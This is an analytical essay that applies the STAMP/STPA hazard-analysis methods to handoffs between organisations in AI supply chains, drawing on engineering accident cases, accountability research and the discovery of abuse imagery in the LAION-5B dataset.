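# Safety hazards at handoffs between organisations in the AI supply chain

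## The organisations in an AI supply chain and how hazard analysis treats them

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations that contribute data, models, hosting or products to an AI system, together with the links between them. For example, a company that offers a chat assistant may rent access to the model from a second company, which obtained it from a third, which trained it on text that a fourth had gathered from the web. A handoff occurs whenever one organisation passes data, a model or a service to another that will build on it. Handoffs let organisations specialise, but they also separate the people who know something about a component from the people who depend on it, and harm can follow even when every organisation does its own part as planned.

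Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did, in aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants that many contractors build and run together. Some researchers have begun to apply two of these engineers' tools, the accident model STAMP and the hazard analysis method STPA, to AI. With both, analysts first identify who controls what and what information they rely on.

### From data to user

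Imagine an open-weight language model, one whose trained parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) anyone can download, run and alter. Its supply chain begins with a data curator, an organisation that collects, filters and releases training data. Here the curator is a non-profit that copies text from several billion web pages, deletes whatever its filters catch and publishes the rest with a short description of the filtering. A trainer, the company that trains the base model, downloads this data and uses it to set the model's parameters. The trainer then teaches the model to refuse certain requests, including requests for medicine doses, and tests those refusals. It releases the parameters with a licence and a model card, a page that describes the model's intended uses and test results.

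The files go to a hosting platform, a site that stores and distributes model files. There a fine-tuner finds them. Fine-tuners are organisations or people who train or edit an existing model further, and this one is a single developer with a few thousand conversations between pharmacists and customers. The extra training produces a derivative model, which the developer uploads to the same platform. An inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them, adds the derivative to its catalogue after compressing it to fit cheaper hardware. Finally a chain of pharmacies connects its app to the inference provider and opens a chat assistant to the public. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model into a product or service for users. (Some laws define "provider" and "deployer" in their own, narrower terms.)

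Each handoff transfers different things. The trainer receives data and a description of it. The fine-tuner receives parameters, a licence and a model card. The pharmacy chain only sends questions over the internet and gets text back. It may know the derivative's name but nothing about the base model or the web pages at the start of the supply chain. "Upstream" means nearer the source of the data or model, and "downstream" means nearer the user, so the inference provider is downstream of the trainer and upstream of the pharmacies.

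Real chains are less tidy, and there are many of them. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model developers, ran automated searches of public web pages dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships described there. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 actors. After the researchers removed unclear entries and rarely mentioned actors, 4,520 actors remained, with 37,472 links among them. A relationship counts as a separate link for each month in which a document reports it. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80 per cent of the relationships between companies.

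In the individual entries, OpenAI is at once a research laboratory, a supplier of models and the deployer of a chatbot. ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business, so the handoff passes through a third company. Scale AI, which labels training data, is upstream of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so a flaw in its methods could affect four competing companies that train models.

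The figure of 9,700 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. Four of the others had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had the wrong status. But about 80 per cent of the links are each supported by only one document, private contracts do not appear at all, and coverage is most complete around the large model developers with which the search began. The filtered network also leaves out individual people, so it would not include the lone developer in the pharmacy example.

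The researchers hope that a map of this kind will help settle who should be accountable for what, since joint production divides responsibility. The map can show who supplies whom, but each entry's one-sentence description is too short to show what a supplier checked before the handoff and what it expected the recipient to check afterwards.

### Accidents as failures of control

Those expectations are central to STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson objects to the usual practice of explaining an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. An investigator has to stop somewhere along the chain, and often stops at an event that is familiar, politically acceptable or easy to fix. After a friendly-fire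 helicopter shootdown over Iraq in 1994, the official report listed among the events that the helicopter pilots had not changed to the required radio frequency. It left out that the pilots were following orders, because the American commander had exempted helicopters from that rule to deal with a different safety concern.

STAMP explains accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of events. A system is safe when its parts stay within certain constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident occurs when a constraint is not adequately enforced. Broken parts are one of several possible reasons. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a car ferry service in Washington state that came to a standstill because rental cars would not start on arrival, although the ferries, the cars and their anti-theft devices were all working. The rental company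 had fitted the devices to disable a car if it moved with its engine off, as every parked car does on a ferry.

From cases like this, Leveson concludes that safety is a property of whole systems. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. She applies this to software too, and calls it misguided to assign a safety level to a software component apart from a particular use. On this view, the trainer in the example, who tested the base model without considering pharmacies, cannot establish alone that the pharmacy's assistant is safe. I agree, but it would be a little too strong to conclude that component tests are worthless. A model that gives out lethal doses on request would be dangerous in most products, and the trainer is well placed to detect that behaviour.

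A household thermostat shows the parts of a control loop. The thermostat is the controller, because it constrains what the boiler does. Switching the boiler on or off is its control action, and the reading from the temperature sensor is its feedback. Its process model, or its picture of what it controls, consists of the current temperature and the temperature the household wants. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the reading rises to 21 degrees, the thermostat switches the boiler off, and the house goes cold. Every part works as designed, but the process model no longer matches the house. When the controller is a person or a company, the process model consists of beliefs, which go out of date in much the same way.

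Leveson takes four conditions for control from systems theory. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of it, and be able to learn its state from feedback. Because of the lamp, the fourth condition is not met, and as a result neither is the third.

### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns this picture of accidents into a procedure, and the same house will do to illustrate it.

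The analyst begins by naming losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned are not willing to accept, such as water damage from a burst pipe. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as an indoor temperature below five degrees when the frost is long and the house is empty. The analyst separates hazards from losses because the household can control the indoor temperature but not the frost. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the indoor temperature must stay above five degrees.

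The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls whom, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. For example, the owner sets the thermostat, the thermostat switches the boiler, and readings travel back up. An arrow means only that a channel exists, and Leveson and Thomas warn against taking it to mean that anyone will obey. They add that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that acts without the feedback it needs, or feedback that reaches someone who cannot act on it.

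In the third step the analyst takes each control action and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways for this to happen:

- The controller does not provide the action. The thermostat leaves the boiler off during a frost.
- The controller provides it where it does harm. The thermostat fires the boiler while the heating circuit has no water in it.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The boiler starts after the pipe has frozen.
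- The action stops too soon or goes on too long. The boiler runs for ten minutes and shuts down before any warmth reaches the pipe.

Leveson and Thomas say these four types cover every possible case. They also require the analyst to state the context in which each action is unsafe, because designers would never have included an action that was always unsafe.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the hazards could occur. Some explain why a controller would act unsafely. It may break down, follow a poor rule, receive a bad instruction from another controller or, as with the lamp, work from a wrong process model. In other scenarios, the controller acts correctly but its action has no effect, as when the thermostat signals the boiler to heat but the boiler has run out of fuel.

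Leveson and Thomas report in their STPA handbook that, in the comparisons made so far, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, often ones that involve software and no broken part. Leveson devised the method, and the handbook deliberately leaves out most references, so a reader cannot judge those comparisons from it. STPA is a worst-case analysis that assigns no probabilities, which Leveson and Thomas defend on the ground that software and people do not fail at random as worn-out metal does. An analyst can rank the results by the seriousness of the loss, but not by how likely it is. Applied to AI handoffs, the method can therefore locate a missing control but cannot estimate how often harm will follow.

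Analysts use STPA to anticipate how accidents could happen. To investigate accidents that have already happened, Leveson and her colleagues use a related method based on the same model. It covers largely the same questions but works backwards from the accident.

### A satellite lost among contractors

On 30 April 1999, a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage took off from Cape Canaveral carrying a Milstar military communications satellite. The satellite was meant for a geosynchronous orbit, some 22,300 miles up, but ended in an orbit of 549 by 3,347 miles, where it was useless. The satellite cost about $800 million and the launcher $433 million. Leveson traces the loss to one wrong constant in a file of more than 700. An engineer had entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476.

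The constant belonged to a filter meant to stop the Centaur from reacting to fuel sloshing about in the satellite. Because the value was ten times too small, the filter reduced the measured roll rate to roughly zero. The flight control software therefore issued commands as if the vehicle were not rolling, when it was in fact rolling back and forth, and the vehicle then began to tumble. Steadying it after the first of three engine burns took almost 85 per cent of the propellant in the small control thrusters. Both programs met their specifications, but the wrong constant in one gave the other a wrong process model. The filter was also unnecessary. The satellite's manufacturer had asked for it early in the programme and later withdrew the request, but Lockheed Martin Astronautics, the prime contractor, kept it for consistency.

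The mistake was an ordinary one. A December 1997 memo listed the correct values and gave the location of an electronic copy. When an engineer looked for that copy in February 1999, it was gone, so he started from another file and typed in five values by hand. Several parties could then have noticed the mistake.

| Party | What it checked | What it missed or took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin engineer who designed the filter | Compared a printout of the constants with the memo, by eye and across different number formats, and signed | Did not know that a colleague had typed the values, or that no simulation would use them |
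| Lockheed Martin quality assurance | That the sign-off report had the proper signatures | The values themselves |
| Honeywell, maker of the software that used the constant | Its own software | Did not have the file with the flight values |
| Lockheed Martin test laboratory | That the two companies' programs worked together | Used a simulation file with the correct design values |
| Analex, Denver office (independent verification) | That the software matched the design, and that constants survived a change of format | Tested with default values, and compared the wrong constant with itself |
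| Analex, Cleveland office | The design value, which was correct | Did not receive the value that would fly |

Most of these checks were sound within their scope. The laboratory and the Denver office could both have run their tests with the real flight values, and would have found the error, but neither thought its equipment could do this. The laboratory had once known that it could, but lost that knowledge in a series of corporate mergers. According to Leveson, nobody tested the actual file because "everyone thought someone else was doing it".

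A week before the launch, Lockheed Martin staff at Cape Canaveral saw roll readings much lower than they expected. One of them left a voice message for the engineers in Denver and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. The Denver engineers spoke to the supervisor after his return and attributed the readings to a change they already knew about. They never asked for the data or spoke to the engineer who had reported the readings. On launch day another engineer ran a check on the low readings, but the checking program used default constants and showed no problem.

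Leveson reports in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that the investigators could not find any one person or group in charge of the whole process by which constants reached the flight software; several people each understood a part. The Air Force was moving from "oversight" of its contractors to a lighter "insight" role that nobody had defined well. The programme office had also halved its support for monitoring software since 1994, partly because the software had caused no problems. Leveson relies on the official accident report, which lacks detail in places, and she concedes that some details of her control structure may be wrong, but the sequence of checks does not depend on them.

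### Boundary areas and overlap areas

Leveson describes two kinds of problem that arise among several controllers. In a boundary area, two controllers look after neighbouring processes and each assumes that the other will deal with what lies between them, so neither acts. She draws on the French psychologist Jacques Leplat, who described a steelworks where a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. In an overlap area, two controllers act on the same thing and their actions may conflict. Before an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, the pilot turned off his flight director, an instrument that guides the approach, and assumed that the co-pilot would do the same. The co-pilot left his on, and the combination put the aircraft into a descent mode that the approach did not call for.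 Leplat found that 67 per cent of the steel industry's incidents with material damage happened in areas where activities overlapped, although these areas were only a small part of the whole.

The untested Milstar file is a boundary case. The readings at the launch site are harder to classify. Leveson suggests that each person who saw them may have assumed a colleague was handling the problem, or that the problem may have fallen between two people's jobs. The accident report does not establish which. The two forms are hard to separate in practice, because shared control can also result in nobody acting.

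The obvious solution, putting one party in command, has drawbacks. Leveson and Thomas compare two controllers in a chain of command with two working side by side. A chain of command makes clear who must do what, but it slows the senior controller's response and makes the system more dependent on the junior one. Controllers working side by side can each react immediately, but responsibility may become so diffuse that neither feels responsible.

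### A control structure for the AI chain

For the pharmacy assistant, the process at the bottom of the diagram is the exchange between the model and the customer, and what the customer does afterwards. The deployer, here the pharmacy chain, is closest to this process. It writes the standing instructions sent with every question, can filter the answers or have a pharmacist review them, and can switch the assistant off. The inference provider chooses the model version and settings, sets terms of use and can close an account. The hosting platform decides which files to carry, can attach warnings or access conditions, and can take a file down. The fine-tuner chooses the additional training data and decides whether to repeat the safety tests. The trainer trains the model to refuse some requests, sets the licence terms and states in the model card what it tested. The curator filters the data and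 describes what the filters may have missed. Regulators, courts and insurers sit above all these organisations.

All these steps are constraints that pass downstream, and feedback should pass back upstream. Customers' complaints and records of harmful answers should reach the pharmacy chain, and those that concern the model should go on to the inference provider, the platform, the fine-tuner and the trainer. If a fault stems from the data, the curator needs to know before the next release. Leveson describes the same exchange for aircraft. Manufacturers must tell customers which operating conditions their safety analysis assumed, and operators must report how the aircraft performs. A model card can record such assumptions for downstream organisations, but those organisations don't routinely send a comparable document back upstream.

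Open weights weaken the return path further. Before release, the trainer has nearly complete control of the model. Afterwards, it can publish a corrected version or change the licence for later releases, but it cannot recall existing copies and receives no information from those on other people's machines. The inference provider has much more control because every question passes through its machines and it can stop serving the model in minutes. A licence is a control action that people may not obey, since it restrains only those who read it and fear that the trainer will enforce it.

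Hazards can also arise when one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not, which Leveson calls asynchronous evolution. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 but flew a different trajectory, and the first Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. In the pharmacy example, the fine-tuner changes the model's parameters, but the trainer's model card continues to circulate with test results for the old ones.

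The pharmacy chain can put ten thousand test questions to its assistant before any customer sees it, whereas the Air Force had one launch in the Milstar case. But the AI chain has less central oversight than the Titan programme, in which a prime contractor held contracts with the other firms and an Air Force directorate oversaw the prime contractor. The non-profit curator, the trainer and the lone developer answer to no common authority except the law, and may have no contract with one another beyond a standard licence.

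Both of Leveson's kinds of problem can occur in such a structure. The trainer expects deployers to check any medical advice, while the pharmacy chain relies on the refusals that the trainer built in, which creates a boundary area. An overlap would occur if the pharmacy chain instructed the model to answer questions about doses while the inference provider filtered out messages that mention certain drugs. A customer who had taken too many tablets and asked what to do would then get no reply.

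### Accountability gaps

An accountability gap is a point where someone could prevent a harm, but no single party has the duty, the information and the power to do so. A party has the duty if a law, contract or public commitment obliges it to act, the information if it knows of the hazard or receives feedback that would reveal it, and the power if it has a control action that would work. These three parts resemble Leveson's conditions for control. Power matches her action condition, and information combines her model and observability conditions. Duty goes further than her goal condition, because a company can adopt safety as a goal without owing it to anyone. Leveson does not draw this parallel, and she distrusts talk of blame because she thinks it ends investigations too early. The test for an accountability gap can show, without assigning blame, that a harm was preventable but no single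 party was in a position to prevent it.

Suppose that the additional training has weakened the model's refusals, and the assistant recommends a dangerous dose. The pharmacy chain has a duty of care to its customers and can switch the assistant off, but it has read only the original model card and believes that the refusals still hold. The fine-tuner could have discovered the change by repeating the trainer's tests, but it had not promised anyone that it would. The inference provider could withdraw the model at once, but it sees only text and does not know that patients are acting on it. The trainer knows how to test for the fault but has no control over the fine-tuned copy. No single party in the supply chain has the duty, the information and the power to prevent the harm, although each of the three exists somewhere in it. If the fine-tuner had warned the pharmacy chain and the pharmacy chain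 had carried on regardless, the cause would be the deployer's neglect of its duty rather than a gap between organisations.

Leveson and Thomas write that within a single company, "If everyone is responsible for safety, then nobody is." They recommend assigning responsibility, authority and accountability together at every level. Management can do this inside a company, but doing it between companies takes a contract, a regulator or a platform with enough leverage to set terms.

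The answer can also depend on whether the parties are taken to be companies or teams. Lockheed Martin as a company had all three parts in 1999: it had the duty as prime contractor, its staff at Cape Canaveral had seen the odd readings, and its laboratory could run the test that would have explained them. But there was a gap between its teams, because the engineer who had the readings did not understand the filter, and the readings never reached the engineers who did. Contracts and laws generally place duties on organisations, so the organisation is the natural unit for the three-part test. However, a company has information in a useful sense only once it has reached someone there who can understand it and act on it.

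## What earlier studies found about divided responsibility

Engineers have used STPA for years on aircraft, cars and railways, but only a handful of studies apply it to AI. The fullest is *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which analysed three AI systems and used the experience to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Legal scholars, computer scientists and social scientists had meanwhile been asking who should answer for a harm when several organisations build a system together. Their work and the STPA research used quite different methods but found some of the same breakdowns in communication.

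### STPA applied to three AI systems

One of the three systems, under development in the Netherlands, uses a simple statistical formula to estimate whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before doctors suspect it. A doctor makes the final decision. Another, in Canada, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes who wear an artificial pancreas. It learns by trial and reward, and nobody approves the individual doses. The third is text-to-image models, which some artists use to draft storyboards for videos.

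The researchers chose systems whose developers they could work with closely, though they had more contact with some than others. For the sepsis warning, they held a preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin system, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months. The storyboarding analysis drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, including people involved in developing such models and artists who work with them. Rismani carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The two co-authors reviewed the results.

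Some components had no fixed place in the control diagrams. For example, a sepsis warning is advice as long as the doctor may ignore it, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on every warning, the software in effect controls the doctor.

Rismani and colleagues sort the unsafe control actions they found into three kinds. Functional ones occur when a controller malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. Others come from poor design decisions or misuse, as when a developer sets a safety filter so loosely that harmful images pass, or a data team picks the wrong clinical variables for the sepsis model. The rest come from poor communication or coordination, as when developers receive safety requirements that are incomplete or arrive too close to launch to act on. These PHASE categories give more information about causes than Leveson's four types, which describe how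 an action goes wrong, such as by coming too late. That makes them useful for studying handoffs, where the same harmful image could result from a carelessly set filter or from an instruction that never arrived.

The researchers found that a missing feedback loop between teams lay behind many of these actions. Model developers often train on a dataset that another group collected and processed earlier, and the two groups have no channel between them. For example, developers had trained models on the image dataset LAION-5B before investigators found abuse imagery in it. In the storyboarding case, a similar gap existed within a single company, between the data scientists and the analyst who set their safety requirements.

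Rismani and colleagues derived these scenarios by brainstorming over the diagrams, so they can show that the development process, as its participants described it, lacks a channel. They did not count how many AI projects lack one or trace an actual injury to a missing channel.

### How far each organisation can see

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that software makes it hard to hold anyone to account, because so many people contribute to it that no one person is responsible for the outcome. Scholars call this the problem of "many hands". Nissenbaum was writing about teams and companies that built a product and perhaps included some components from elsewhere. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem has since changed, because suppliers now often keep running their components after a customer has built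 them into a product. Typically nobody controls the whole chain. Even a home thermostat may depend on data from a national weather service, which depends on thermometers that other people own.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but may be unable to find out about anyone further away. This undermines risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a model was made and how people will use it. Often no single party knows enough about both.

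Several organisations in a supply chain may each add standing instructions to the same language model, and according to *Position is Power* (2025), each can see only its own. A pharmacy chain could test its instructions carefully and still not know what other instructions the model receives.

Commercial secrecy is one reason why knowledge of a risk may not reach the organisation that uses a system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives two others. The supplier may not know that it has created the risk, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact. A duty to disclose known risks would overcome secrecy but do little in the other two cases, because nobody yet knows of a risk to disclose.

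Cobbe and colleagues reason from law, market structure and earlier research. They did not measure how far along the supply chain companies can see, so "one or two steps" is an informed estimate. They also write mainly about models that customers rent as a service. Such a supplier sees little of what happens downstream but can still change the model, rewrite the terms or cut a customer off. A trainer that releases open weights sees just as little and has also given up most of that power.

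### Where engineers think their responsibility ends

The people who build these systems could in principle make up for what the organisations cannot see. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI practitioners about harms that their work might enable. They included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 staff, as well as four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. Most acknowledged that harms could occur but tended to think that dealing with them was somebody else's job.

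Interviewees' views on who was responsible depended on where they worked in the supply chain. One who worked far upstream compared the work to making machinery for pipes, which a customer might then use to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain had assembled translation demos from open-source components. The engineer did not take full responsibility for the components, assumed that the next engineer would know about bias, and placed final responsibility with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead close to the users, whose company sold virtual reality software to defence customers, was glad to have programme managers as a "buffer".

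Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes with modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that others can use without knowing what is inside. Modularity lets many people work on a large program at once, but engineers also learn from it to treat anything outside their own part as someone else's concern. If the translation client assumes that the engineer has already dealt with bias, neither of them will check, and the result is one of Leveson's boundary areas.

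More documentation would not always help. One interviewee, a student building software to detect cancer in X-ray images, did not know how the machine's light levels affected the pictures. Widder and Nafus doubt that a better description of the dataset would have solved this, because the student was poorly placed to interpret it. The Milstar engineer who noticed the odd roll readings was in a similar position.

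The interviews also contain exceptions. One company cancelled a contract after a customer used its software in a way that drew public criticism. A team that disliked a project to track garment workers gave it low priority until the client went away. Another company offered the same machine learning framework both as open source and as a download that required an email address. An engineer there preferred the download because "We know who they are, we can email them". An address list is a modest safeguard, but it would let a trainer warn people who had downloaded a faulty model.

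Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts, and all but one of the interviewees identified as men. The interviews record what people said about their responsibilities, which may differ from what they do, and they predate most of today's open-weight models. They cannot establish how common each attitude is, but they make it plausible that a warning could go unsent even where a channel exists, because the person who could send it does not see that as part of the job.

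### Who can put a harm right

The same divisions also make it harder to respond to a harm once it has occurred. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish four responses. Recourse halts the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention stops it before it happens. Each response must be technically, physically and legally possible, and the parties whose cooperation it needs must agree to it or have no choice.

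Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital case. A supplier of dictation software releases an update that is better overall but worse at recognising a few medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. The resulting errors enter patient records, and another company's sepsis model uses those records and underestimates the danger to some patients. Doctors respond too slowly, and several hospitals drop the sepsis model, whose maker may not know that the dictation supplier exists.

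What happens next depends on who owns each part of the chain. A single firm that owned all of it could find and fix the fault without asking anyone, but the hospitals would have to wait until the firm chose to do so, and they could not reject one component alone. If one firm supplied both models and an independent company ran the patient records, the records company would be well placed to notice the change but could not alter the models. In an open market of small firms, a hospital could switch to a different sepsis model, but the new model would use the same faulty transcripts.

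The pharmacy example illustrates the difference between the power to stop a harm and the power to correct it. The pharmacy chain can switch its assistant off, but restoring the lost refusals takes someone who holds the model's parameters and knows how to train it. With open weights, unlike rented models, the fine-tuner or the inference provider can attempt the repair without waiting for the trainer. Because the example is hypothetical, it cannot show which market produces less harm.

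### Whether STPA suits a supply chain

STPA comes from industries in which somebody is usually in charge. The PHASE guideline keeps that assumption and places controllers with more authority higher in the diagram. A trainer sits above the fine-tuner in the sense that it made the base model, but it can enforce almost nothing after releasing the weights. The guideline draws control actions as vertical arrows, and uses sideways arrows for things that collaborators pass to each other without constraining the recipient. By that rule, publishing a model's weights is not a control action, and an analyst who looked only at the vertical arrows would miss most of the handoff.

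The choice of boundary can also create gaps. Under PHASE, analysts should draw the boundary around the parts of a system that its designers have some control over. A trainer following this advice would end its analysis at the release and a fine-tuner would begin at the download, so both might miss a safeguard that disappears between the two. Rismani and colleagues answer that shared control actions and feedback connect the boundaries, so that interactions across them stay visible. This works if one analyst can draw both sides, as Rismani could with cooperative developers, but companies that do not know each other are unlikely to give anyone that access.

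Formal authority can also be misleading. Cobbe and colleagues point out that under EU data protection law, a small firm that rents an AI service probably counts as the party giving instructions and the provider as the party following them, although the provider writes the contract and controls the model. A diagram based on legal roles would therefore wrongly place the firm above the provider. They also note that a chain may take a different path each time it runs, so its full structure may be apparent only after it has produced a result. Under PHASE, analysts are supposed to revise the diagram when the structure changes, but they can do so only after someone notices the change.

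Defenders of the method can reply that missing authority is itself a finding. STPA looks for inadequate control, and Rismani and colleagues say a strength of PHASE is that it maps where people and technical systems lack control as well as where they have it. If the trainer has no control over a fine-tuned copy, any constraint the trainer wants must be in place before release, or a hosting platform or inference provider must enforce it afterwards. This practical result agrees with the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), which suggests that the way a system is released should help determine who is responsible for addressing its harms. STPA is also not the only approach that expects someone to be in charge. Writing about Cobbe and colleagues' article, a reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, observes that most proposed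 rules for algorithms assume a party with the power to control the system.

The reply is convincing on diagnosis but weaker on remedies, because STPA produces safety requirements, and a requirement needs someone with the authority to carry it out. Rismani and colleagues also concede that a diagram of control and feedback captures collaboration and social influence poorly. In Widder and Nafus's interviews, such influences sometimes affected engineers more than formal control did, as when they worried about their reputations or about what to tell friends who asked about their work.

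### How good the evidence for STPA is

Support for analysing whole systems also comes from outside STPA's own record. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of industrial disasters to support Leveson's view that safe components do not make a safe system. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They write that AI developers routinely treat good benchmark results, trained refusals and filters as if these established safety. In the sepsis case, for example, Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the warning model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, even though a doctor who trusts it too much could still miss a sick baby.

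Kroll and colleagues present the Boeing 737 MAX mainly as a case of business pressure, but their account also applies to the handoff of a model from one use to another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A deployer makes the same kind of inference when it relies on a trainer's test results for a different product. Disaster histories can show that such inferences sometimes fail, but not how often, because they leave out the many reused components that caused no trouble.

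While developing PHASE, Rismani and colleagues used text-to-image models to compare STPA with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an older method that goes through the ways each part could fail. They judged STPA more structured and better at catching hazards that come from a company's development process or from the way a product uses a model, though they went on to base a guideline on STPA.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two Google engineers worked part-time for five months on a pilot applying STPA to the reliability of the company's own services. They found defects whose discovery at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If the estimate is right, that is a large benefit for so little work. Google engineers have since described other successes, including critical design flaws that traditional methods had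 missed and STPA caught, saving months of rework (Klein, 2025, *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*).

The estimate of four incidents is a judgement about what would have happened, and it assumes that someone would have acted on the findings in time. Google did not have a second pair of engineers spend the same five months on the same services using another method, so some of the benefit may have come from giving two capable people time to look for problems. Tim Falzone, who co-wrote the pilot report, also advocates the approach. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) present STAMP as the future of reliability work across the technology industry.

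Even a controlled trial at Google would not show whether STPA works across an AI supply chain. The pilot covered outages in one company's services, where engineers can ask colleagues how a component works and a manager can order a repair. Neither Google's engineers nor Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on organisations linked only by a download and a standard licence. STPA also does not provide probabilities, which would be a limitation in either setting.

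## From data curator to trainer: abuse imagery in LAION-5B and in Amazon's web data

Companies trained some of the best-known image generators on LAION-5B, a public dataset curated by LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a non-profit that publishes datasets and tools for machine learning research. Little more than a download connected LAION to these companies. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, showed in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that hundreds of the dataset's entries led to images known to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). By the time he published, trainers had already used the data. Amazon later found such images in its own web data and removed them before training, but the child-protection centre that received its reports could do nothing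 with them.

### A dataset of links and captions

LAION built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of a large part of the web. For each picture, it took the web address and the short description that site owners write for people who cannot see the image, then used an existing model to discard entries whose picture and description did not match. It released the dataset in 2022 with about 5.8 billion entries. Each entry contains a link, a caption, the picture's dimensions and a few automatic estimates, including the probability that the picture is sexually explicit. The dataset does not contain the pictures themselves, so each trainer runs a program that downloads its own copies from the websites.

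LAION knew that some of the images might be illegal. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), one of its lead engineers told a researcher in a public chat in 2021 that LAION had tried to remove such images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". The filters relied on keywords and on a model that classified what each picture showed. Thiel told Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that some of the keywords were poorly chosen. He thought that with advice from a child-safety organisation, LAION could have removed every image that such organisations already knew about.

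Parts of the dataset were used to train Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight text-to-image models. Stability AI, the London company behind the models, had funded the dataset's development. LAION's software had rated most of the abuse images, which Thiel matched later, as very likely to be sexually explicit. This gave the trainers a second opportunity to keep them out, since they could have dropped everything with a high rating without knowing which pictures were illegal. According to Thiel, the trainers of the first Stable Diffusion models kept the highly rated entries in. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had used a filtered subset and had fine-tuned its models afterwards, but it did not specify what the filter removed. It added that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5, which drew most of the criticism.

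A trainer could check the data itself, as Google did. The developers of its image generator Imagen examined LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset from the same curator, found pornography and racist slurs in it, and judged it unfit for public use. Google said that it had trained only the first research version of Imagen on that data and had never released that version.

### A warning that took seven months

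In August 2022 someone reported an entry in LAION-5B on Hugging Face, a large hosting platform for models and datasets, because its caption seemed to refer to child abuse. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead, but that LAION had removed the entry anyway because the caption was inappropriate. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who came across the exchange, told 404 Media the seven-month delay was "highly questionable".

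The reply came late and dealt with only one entry, although such a caption was also evidence about the filters that had let it through. In STPA terms, feedback reached the controller, which corrected a single item but did not update its process model of the whole dataset.

Champandard took his concerns to Stanford. Thiel's team found no known abuse images in the first sample it checked, but it decided to work out how to search the dataset properly and began in September 2023. Meanwhile, after Champandard had posted about his concerns, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist wrote publicly that people had spent a lot of time looking for such images and that "none has been found". The searches so far had indeed found none, but few people were able to search effectively. Most American institutions are not allowed to view abuse images even to confirm what they are, and Thiel told Hendrix that this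 was why the evidence had remained anecdotal.

### How to search without looking

Thiel's team relied mainly on hashes, which are short codes computed from files that work like fingerprints. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of images that their analysts have confirmed as abuse, so a computer can recognise a listed image without anyone having to look at it. A cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so a resized copy still produces a similar code. Users of perceptual hashes must decide how similar two codes have to be to count as a match. A looser threshold finds more altered copies but also produces more false alarms.

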